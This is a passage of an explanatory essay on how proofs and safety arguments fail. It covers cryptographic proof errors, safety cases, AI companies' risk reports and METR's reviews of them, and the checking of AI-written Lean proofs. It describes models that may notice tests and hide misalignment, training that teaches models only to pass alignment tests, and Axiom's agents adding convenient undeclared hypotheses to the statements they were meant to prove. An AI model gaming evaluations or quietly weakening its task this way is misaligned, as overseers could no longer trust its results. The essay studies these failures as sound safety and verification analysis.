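In 2004 Phillip Rogaway published OCB2, a method that encrypts a message and adds a tag so the receiver can detect forgeries. It came with a security proof and became an ISO standard. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu published what they called "practical attacks" on OCB2, as Bernstein records in the list of proof errors.

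The simplest attack takes a few lines of algebra. Let $E$ be a trusted component that scrambles one block of data with a secret key. The symbol $\oplus$ means adding two blocks bit by bit without carrying, so that adding the same block twice cancels it. OCB2 derives a secret mask $L$ for each message, and further masks $2L$, $4L$ and so on. It encrypts a message of two full blocks $M_1$ and $M_2$ as

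$$C_1 = E(M_1 \oplus 2L) \oplus 2L, \qquad C_2 = M_2 \oplus E(\ell \oplus 4L),$$

where $\ell$ is a block recording the length of the last block. The last block gets different treatment from the others. In a one-block message, the first block is also the last, so its ciphertext is $M_1 \oplus E(\ell \oplus 2L)$ and its tag is $E(M_1 \oplus 2L \oplus 4L)$.

The attacker asks for the encryption of a message whose first block is $\ell$ itself:

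1. From the reply, the attacker knows $C_1 = E(\ell \oplus 2L) \oplus 2L$. Adding $M_2$ to $C_2$ also gives $E(\ell \oplus 4L)$.
2. The attacker sends the receiver the one-block ciphertext $C_1 \oplus \ell$.
3. The receiver decrypts it by adding $E(\ell \oplus 2L)$, which leaves $\ell \oplus 2L$.
4. The correct tag for that block is $E(\ell \oplus 2L \oplus 2L \oplus 4L)$. The two copies of $2L$ cancel, leaving $E(\ell \oplus 4L)$, which the attacker already has.

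The receiver accepts the forgery every time, even though the attacker doesn't know the key. Within weeks, other cryptographers extended the attack to read encrypted messages.

The security proof for OCB2 made a familiar mistake by applying a theorem whose condition did not hold. OCB2 adds some masks both before and after applying $E$, and others only before. Rogaway's theorem about combining these two treatments requires that no mask ever gets both treatments. The attack makes the mask $2L$ get both, one when the sender encrypts and the other when the receiver decrypts. The Kepler errata include a similar mismatch between a lemma and the results it used, but a change of wording was enough to fix it. Inoue and Minematsu's attack showed that the security claim for OCB2 was false, and ISO withdrew the method from its standard. A small change to how OCB2 handles the last block repairs it, and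 the attack does not work on the versions of OCB before and after it.

XCB, a method for encrypting disks, is a worse case because two published proofs of its security reached false conclusions. David McGrew and Scott Fluhrer published the first in 2007, and XCB later became an IEEE standard. In 2013 Debrup Chakraborty and colleagues found errors in that proof and an attack on messages of certain lengths. They published a new proof for the remaining lengths. In 2024 two groups showed that XCB is insecure for those lengths as well.

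These cases show that a false conclusion can survive peer review and standardization for 14 or 17 years. They do not provide a failure rate, since nobody lists the security proofs that have held up, but they weaken the argument that flawed proofs usually have true conclusions. A mathematician usually tries to prove something that the evidence already supports, whereas a cryptographer has just invented the method being proved secure. Apart from the proof, the main evidence for the method's security is that nobody has broken it yet, and people who trust the proof may not try very hard to break it.

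Bernstein also points to a survey by Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes of flawed proofs in cryptography. The survey also covers correct theorems that people interpret as stronger than they are.

### Safety cases

Outside cryptography, most safety arguments are not built around a proof. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organized argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A typical safety case divides a main claim, such as "the aircraft is safe to fly", into smaller claims about particular hazards, and supports each with tests, calculations or experience.

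In 2006 William Greenwell, John Knight, Michael Holloway and Jacob Pease looked for faulty reasoning in three real safety cases, two for European air traffic control and one for a planned nuclear waste store in Switzerland. They found fallacies in all three and used them to build a classification that includes circular reasoning, unsupported assertions and the omission of key evidence. A fallacy is closest to what mathematicians call a gap, since the airspace may well have been safe even though the document did not establish it. Three documents are too few to estimate an error rate, and deciding what counts as a fallacy takes judgement, as Lamport's classification of Bergman's reviews did.

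The Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft is the best-known case in which the conclusion was wrong as well. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had missed this danger when they drew up the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005.

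Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that a careful safety case for the Nimrod would have identified the hazard and prevented the loss. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". He said the safety case had become paperwork because people widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after flying successfully for 30 years.

Kevin Buzzard reasoned in much the same way about crystalline cohomology and was right. But every calculation with crystalline cohomology tests the same theory, whereas the Nimrod changed when the air force added in-flight refuelling years after the aircraft entered service. The earlier flights were therefore no evidence about that hazard. Thirty years of flying by a small fleet is also too little experience to rule out a rare fire.

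The engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people write them to show that a system is safe and so look for evidence that it is. Mathematicians writing a proof also know the conclusion they want, but a referee has no stake in it. Ord and colleagues recommend that a second team argue that the system is dangerous, and that the two teams criticize each other's work.

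### Risk reports about AI

AI companies have begun to publish arguments of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on misalignment, the chance that its models pursue aims their developers did not intend. The argument consists of eight claims, mostly graded in words rather than numbers. One is that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training process itself, and tests of the finished model. In each of these four, the report calls such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

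Combining four modest assurances into a strong one is reasonable if they can fail only for unrelated reasons. Suppose two kinds of evidence would each miss a misaligned model 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. If both fail exactly when the model recognizes that it is being tested, both miss it 20% of the time. The report lists as a limitation that models may notice tests more often than Anthropic believes.

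In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

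This resembles what happened to Walter's paper on simple groups, where experts rejected the argument but kept the conclusion. The replacement argument there, Lyons and Solomon's route to the Unbalanced Group Theorem, will always work, whereas limited capability stops being a reason for reassurance once a company builds a more capable model. If the safety argument then has to depend on the safeguards, the weaknesses that METR found will matter much more.

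Several of METR's other reviews followed the same pattern:

- METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) disputed part of the core argument but agreed that the risk was low.
- In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk from AI systems that automate AI research. On the report's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic, but other evidence led it to accept the conclusion.
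- METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. It found it plausible, however, that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A reviewer who keeps agreeing for different reasons provides some independent support, like a second proof of the same theorem. That support would be stronger if outsiders could examine it. A referee reran the whole Kepler verification, but outsiders can't do the same for these safety arguments. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Anthropic could also veto publication of the October review of misalignment, though Jurkovic and colleagues report that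 it made no redactions.

OpenAI has also moved toward safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

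Writing out a safety argument should in itself help expose gaps. Hales found the largest gap in the Kepler proof while expanding the text, before any computer checked it. But the Nimrod's safety case was also a long, structured document, and the people who wrote it treated the work as a formality.

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it is too early to talk of verifying safety cases. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims are too imprecise to "verify" or "disprove", and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so readers can judge the conclusions themselves.

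If Cotra is right, nobody can yet defensibly estimate either input that Ord and colleagues added. The formula still helps identify which claims deserve attention. A company that reports a very low risk should explain why harm would be unlikely even if its main argument failed, and METR's point about limited capabilities is one such explanation.

### Machine-checked guarantees

Some researchers want to replace informal arguments about AI with proofs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a computer-checkable proof that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can also be probabilistic, such as that the chance of a forbidden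 outcome is less than one in a million.

Using a proved checker on an AI's decisions is attractive because nobody has to understand how the AI reaches them. The CompCert compiler applies the same principle when it assigns variables to registers. An unproved program chooses the assignment, and a proved checker verifies it.

Critics reply that writing the proof is easier than modelling the world and specifying what to prove. Andrew Dickson points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that applying them to the physical world takes a model that is accurate enough. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would take a model of the human body far more detailed than anything biologists have. It would also take a formal definition of "harmless", which could itself contain errors. The experts who specified seL4 made about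 150 errors in the specification, even though the system was small and they had designed it themselves.

The three-part breakdown clarifies the disagreement. Suppose an argument has a 99% chance of an adequate theory, and a 95% chance each of an adequate model and correct calculations. The chance of a flaw is then about 11%. A perfect machine check of the calculations would lower it only to about 6%, and would help less if the model were less likely to be adequate.

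Errors in the world model could be more harmful when an AI system searches for actions. If the system considers millions of plans and picks one that looks excellent according to the model, it may well pick one for which the model is wrong. Axiom's agents did something similar when they added convenient hypotheses to the statements they had to prove.

Supporters of the approach answer that the model need not describe everything. It can include its own uncertainty, or cover one limited task, such as controlling a power grid. They add that informal safety cases also rely on a model of the world, usually an unwritten one, and that critics can challenge a written model line by line.

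Work on software since 2024 supports both sides. The effort required to produce proofs was once a strong objection to the proposal, and Claude's proofs about 123 libraries suggest that it is falling quickly. But those theorems concern crashes and memory errors on a modelled processor, where the specification is short and the hardware's behaviour is well documented. The same methods could strengthen the software that confines an AI system during testing. But to prove that the system will not harm anyone after its release, someone would first have to write a specification of harm and a model of the people it deals with.

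## What this implies for AI-generated proofs

AI systems now write proofs both in prose and in Lean, and they write more than people can read. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Greiffenhagen's interviewees estimated that refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours. At that rate, one person would need roughly 5,800 to 7,200 hours to referee the whole release, or three to four years of full-time work. Producing the papers was much quicker. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

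Refereeing also relies on an author who can answer questions, as Wiles did for Katz. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that OpenAI's papers list only the company as author. OpenAI has a reputation to protect, but readers have no individual to question. They could not question the model either, because OpenAI had not released it.

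Training also makes AI-generated proofs different from human ones, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever is rewarded. If proofs are graded as prose, a wrong proof that looks right gets the same reward as a correct one. If a proof assistant checks them, a wrong proof gets no reward, but a correct proof of an easier statement still might. Human authors also want their papers accepted, but they usually want to know whether the theorem is true as well.

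### Informal proofs in the OpenAI release

The 722 papers concern 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. They report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI claimed results on about 9% of those attempted.

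About 45% of the papers in OpenAI's release came with some Lean code, by Kevin Buzzard's count on Xena. That leaves about 397 papers whose proofs exist only in prose. OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release.

One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers that had no Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error, often just a minor slip, had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on.

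Three out of 397 is about 0.8%. The true share of papers with a serious error could be much higher, because this figure counts only errors that someone found and OpenAI could not repair. OpenAI also revised 14 other papers. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) says the changes included repairs to proofs and corrections to statements. Adding those 14 gives 17 out of 722, or 2.4%, though some of the revisions only clarified an assumption or updated a reference.

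When Buzzard wrote in mid-November, the number of withdrawals was still three. That number is not reassuring, because nobody had read the papers as closely as George Bergman read the ones he reviewed. If the 397 papers had wrong results as often as the 84 he reviewed (13%), about 52 of them would contain one.

In an earlier test called First Proof, experts set ten research problems and OpenAI published an attempt at each. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after hearing from specialists, OpenAI thought at least five attempts were probably correct. OpenAI had been confident about another, but later concluded from the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis that it was wrong. Ten attempts by an older model are too few to give a useful error rate, but they show that OpenAI's confidence was not a reliable guide.

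Errors can also spread between papers in the release, as the sign error did. Another paper claims to settle a version of Hilbert's tenth problem by proving that no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that its 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed, so a referee would also have to check those two papers.

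Some of the shortcuts that referees use may not work on AI-written papers. The set theorist Asaf Karagila had promised a bottle of whisky to anyone who settled a question about the Partition Principle, and one of the papers claims to do so. Karagila can usually skim a set theory paper and get a good idea of the argument, but a brief look at this one left a different impression. In *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics*, Karagila (2026) calls it "unclear, muddled", with odd terminology, unexpected lemmas and poorly chosen references. Karagila was criticizing the writing and did not identify a mathematical error. But knowing where the difficulty in a proof ought to be is less useful to a referee when the paper has an unfamiliar structure.

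### Buzzard's four questions

A proof in Lean removes most of this work, but only if the code proves what the paper claims. In November 2026 Buzzard listed four questions to ask before believing that a theorem "is checked in Lean", particularly if an AI system wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

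A person has to answer the first question by reading. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is instead Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers impressive. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorems. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were finished.

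Readers who see "Lean" next to a paper could easily assume that the code proves more than it does. These 38 papers would pass the other three tests, since the code can be a valid proof of a weaker result.

Compiling the code is simple in principle, but large projects need powerful computers. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He declined to say anything about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also runs AI-written code in a sandbox, cut off from the rest of the computer, because a Lean file is a program and could delete his files.

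A successful compilation rules out unfinished steps and unintentional bugs in tactics. According to Lean's reference manual, this assumes that any imported libraries were written honestly. Code can also change the meaning of familiar symbols. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line redefines the plus sign for natural numbers as multiplication. The second "proves" $1 + 0 = 0$, which is correct under the new definition because $1 \times 0 = 0$. The code compiles, a list of its axioms shows nothing unusual, and Lean displays the theorem as $1 + 0 = 0$. The kernel correctly checked a true statement about multiplication.

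The Comparator tool guards against this. Someone writes a short "challenge" file that contains the statement, with "sorry" in place of the proof. According to Lean's instructions, the user also provides a separate solution file and a list of permitted axioms. In Rute's example, the challenge file would use ordinary addition, so the solution would not match it. OpenAI's repository contains challenge files for Comparator, but people still have to check that each one states the right theorem.

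The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture would have failed the fourth question. The remedy is to also run several up-to-date, independently written checkers.

By mid-November, nobody had run all these tests systematically on OpenAI's release, with one exception, a 199-page paper proving that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, and Leech and colleagues link to an outside check of the proof. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded this result six weeks later. For the rest of OpenAI's release, Buzzard had no reason to expect failures and thought the work just hadn't been done yet.

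In a smaller example, Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files on a website written by AI agents, and the answers differ. Six checkers accepted every file, but the agents found 13 statements on the site that claimed more than the files proved. Two of the files had also stopped compiling because Lean had changed. The count of 13 is rough because the agents were checking their own site and listed another 20 possible mismatches without correcting them.

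### How often translations change the meaning

Published scores can overstate how well AI systems translate statements into Lean. On miniF2F, a set of competition problems, the best published systems had scored 97% for translating problems into Lean and 69% for proving statements already in Lean. If those rates held for a system that did both, it would solve about $0.97 \times 0.69$, or 67%, of the problems. But when a system had to translate each problem, prove it, and show that the proof answered the original question, the best result was about 36%. These figures predate the models of 2026, which are far better at both tasks, but the gap shows that separate scores for translation and proof are not enough to judge a system that must do both.

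Some changes of meaning are harmless because the formalizers declare them. In May 2026 the company Logical Intelligence formalized a paper by ChatGPT that gave a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős. The formal version assumed a deep theorem of number theory whose proof takes more than 100 pages, so Lean had checked only that the theorem implies the counterexample. *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, by skybrian, quotes at length from Buzzard's blog post about this. A month later Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used OpenAI's Sol model to prove the missing theorem in three weeks and 1.2 million lines of Lean.

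An undeclared assumption is more dangerous than a declared one, because a reader may mistake the conditional result for the full one. Axiom's agents produced many proofs with undeclared assumptions while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, and the company had to delete them.

A formal proof can also establish the right theorem by a different argument from the one in the paper. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow proves that solutions can "blow up" to infinite speeds, but Bastounis and colleagues found that its Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is proved, but readers cannot assume that Lean has checked an intermediate step they take from the paper. Hales's team said clearly that its formal proof did not certify the 1998 text, whereas a company that releases a paper and a Lean file together invites readers to treat them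 as one proof.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found his proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and published it on 20 November 2026. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper explaining the argument. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that, according to Alpöge, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. People cannot check a proof that long by reading it.

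The statement, however, is short. The zeta function is

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

when the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. Mathlib already contained this definition:

```lean
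def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is that if $s$ is a zero of the zeta function and is not 1 or one of the numbers −2, −4, −6, …, then $s$ has real part 1/2. A mathematician can compare this with the textbook version in a few minutes.

Every symbol is still worth reading. Leaving out the condition about −2, −4 and −6 would make the statement false, because −2 is a zero and its real part is not 1/2, so no proof would compile. But writing `n : ℂ` instead of `n : ℕ` would allow $n$ to be any complex number. Every $s$ equals $-2(n+1)$ for $n = -s/2 - 1$, so the condition would exclude every $s$. The statement would then be trivially true, and a proof would take a line or two.

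Alpöge could not have made such a change to suit his proof, because the definition was in Mathlib before he started, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out. Experts in Lean and in number theory had already examined it.

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four of Buzzard's questions. Dozens of people had compiled the code and produced the same file of raw proof data. Volunteers had written a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches that statement exactly, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

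Individual mathematicians published their own checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files used in the proof with the official copies and found them byte-for-byte identical. The comparison matters because a release could include a doctored copy of Mathlib that defines `riemannZeta` as some simpler function. The compilation had finished by 20 November, and nanoda, an independent checker, took less than half an hour to check the exported proof.

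Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explained why the five formal theorems mean what they should, and used Claude Code to search all the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption. Anyone can rerun the scripts. Although Claude helped check a proof by Claude, the results came from Lean's kernel and nanoda, which are ordinary programs.

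Length makes an informal proof less reliable because every extra page gives the author another chance to make a mistake and the referee another chance to miss it. A kernel checks every line equally strictly, so the 17 million lines made the check slower and required a bigger computer but added nothing that a person had to take on trust. A version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, appeared on 25 November and also passed the checks. The shorter version was much more convenient but did not make the theorem any more certain.

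Alpöge's release also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet $L$-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are distributed in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. This required more reading. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* notes that the release supplies its own statements for these functions, in which details such as strict inequalities matter. The simplest example, built from the odd numbers, is

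$$L(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{5^s} + \cdots = \left(1 - \frac{1}{2^s}\right)\zeta(s).$$

The first factor has infinitely many zeros with real part 0, such as $s = 2\pi i/\ln 2$, or about $9.06i$, so the hypothesis has to be restricted to zeros with real part strictly greater than 0. Writing $\ge$ instead of $>$ would make the statement false. The statements total about twenty lines, so a reader can check each detail like this.

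A statement takes much longer to check when it depends on many new definitions. Reading the roughly 5,600 lines of definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups would take more than 90 hours at a minute a line, compared with a few minutes for the Riemann hypothesis. A few thousand lines of unfamiliar definitions can therefore leave real doubt about what the computer has proved, even though millions of lines of proof may cause little difficulty.

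### AI systems as error finders

AI systems can also find errors in informal proofs, including errors by other AI systems. In July 2026 Buzzard wanted a formal treatment of finite flat group schemes, which he needed for his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He gave some classic papers to Claude Fable and ChatGPT, had them write an exposition together, read it, and passed it to Logos, a company with a formalization tool. The next day Logos told him that one claim was false and provided an explicit counterexample. The AI-written text had described a standard construction incorrectly, and Buzzard had missed the error.

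Buzzard was struck that the system had refuted the claim instead of reporting that it could not follow the argument. A referee stuck on a step does not know whether the paper is at fault, but a counterexample shows that it is.

Days later, a mathematician named Akhil wrote that Sol had found a counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck. In an ordinary group with four elements, combining four copies of any element gives the identity. Grothendieck had asked whether the corresponding rule holds for group schemes, geometric objects whose points can be combined like the elements of a group. Sol had found a group scheme of order 4 for which the rule fails.

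Akhil sent a 12-page explanation to Buzzard, who had once spent a week working on the problem himself. Buzzard replied that he did not read informal mathematics written by AI and asked for a Lean version. Fable produced one in four hours. In less than five minutes, Buzzard looked through its 1,076 lines to make sure they contained only mathematics, confirmed the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, and compiled the proof.

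His rule makes sense because AI systems can write proofs more easily than people can check them. Writing the Lean version took the AI system four more hours, but it saved a human expert from working through 12 pages that might have been wrong. The rule works less well when the statement needs definitions that Mathlib lacks.

People also use AI models to check human proofs. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that claimed to prove the same hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Referees would probably have needed months. The draft also illustrates that length is a poor guide to reliability, since it was far shorter than Alpöge's proof, but readers had to judge its steps without a kernel.

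An AI objection can be mistaken, and some of the objections in Google DeepMind's Formal Papers may be. A counterexample that Lean accepts removes most of that uncertainty, provided the formal claim matches the one in the paper.

An error does the least harm when it is found before publication. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes using AI to formalize new research papers and gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can follow. If this becomes common, authors will have to confirm that the formal statements are right, which they are well placed to do because they know what they meant.

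### Proofs that nobody understands

Mathematicians also read proofs to learn why a theorem is true and to pick up methods they can use elsewhere. None of the checks on Alpöge's proof provides that understanding or those methods. Friedman adds that trusting Lean is "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but, without having studied the proofs, does not claim to know that they are true.

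Others object to the way companies publish the results. In response to OpenAI's release, a group of professional mathematicians who want to protect mathematics as a work of human intelligence urged colleagues to stop working with the company. According to 金融界, the group saw publishing more than 700 documents at once as a display of power rather than scholarship, and Terence Tao reposted its statement.

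Almost everyone who cited the classification of finite simple groups appealed to authority in the same way, by relying on specialists. Someone who doubts a Lean proof can at least rerun the checks. Friedman's point still holds, though, because they can do so without learning any mathematics.

A checked proof also gives people something reliable to study. Peter Scholze learned why his own argument worked while others were formalizing it, and within a day mathematicians began trying to understand Alpöge's proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides that proof into 14 parts. Nearly all the difficulty lies in one estimate about sums over the primes, which comes from the theory of automorphic forms. The Riemann hypothesis then follows from the estimate by more familiar analysis.

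Rubinstein has written a guide to the proof with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. It grew from 164 to 265 pages in one day and is meant to resemble classical number theory. For now it reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen further claims and does not fully prove any of them. The guide needs the same scrutiny as OpenAI's papers because it is an informal text written partly by AI, and Lean's acceptance of the original proof does not guarantee that the guide describes it correctly.

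Understanding AI-generated proofs will take longer if nobody rewards that work. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems accepts any correct proof and does not try to measure whether the code is readable or reusable. OpenAI says it will fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but are alarmed by calls to do it as fast as possible. They think a badly organized effort would be more likely to cause "lasting damage" than merely to waste resources.

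Understanding also helps people find errors that a kernel cannot detect. Experts had tested crystalline cohomology through decades of use, but a theorem whose proof nobody has read is tested much less in this way. That matters little for the Riemann hypothesis, because its statement is short and familiar. But if a theorem depends on a long list of new definitions and one of them is wrong, the first person to notice may be a mathematician who tries to use the theorem and finds that it does not mean what everyone thought.
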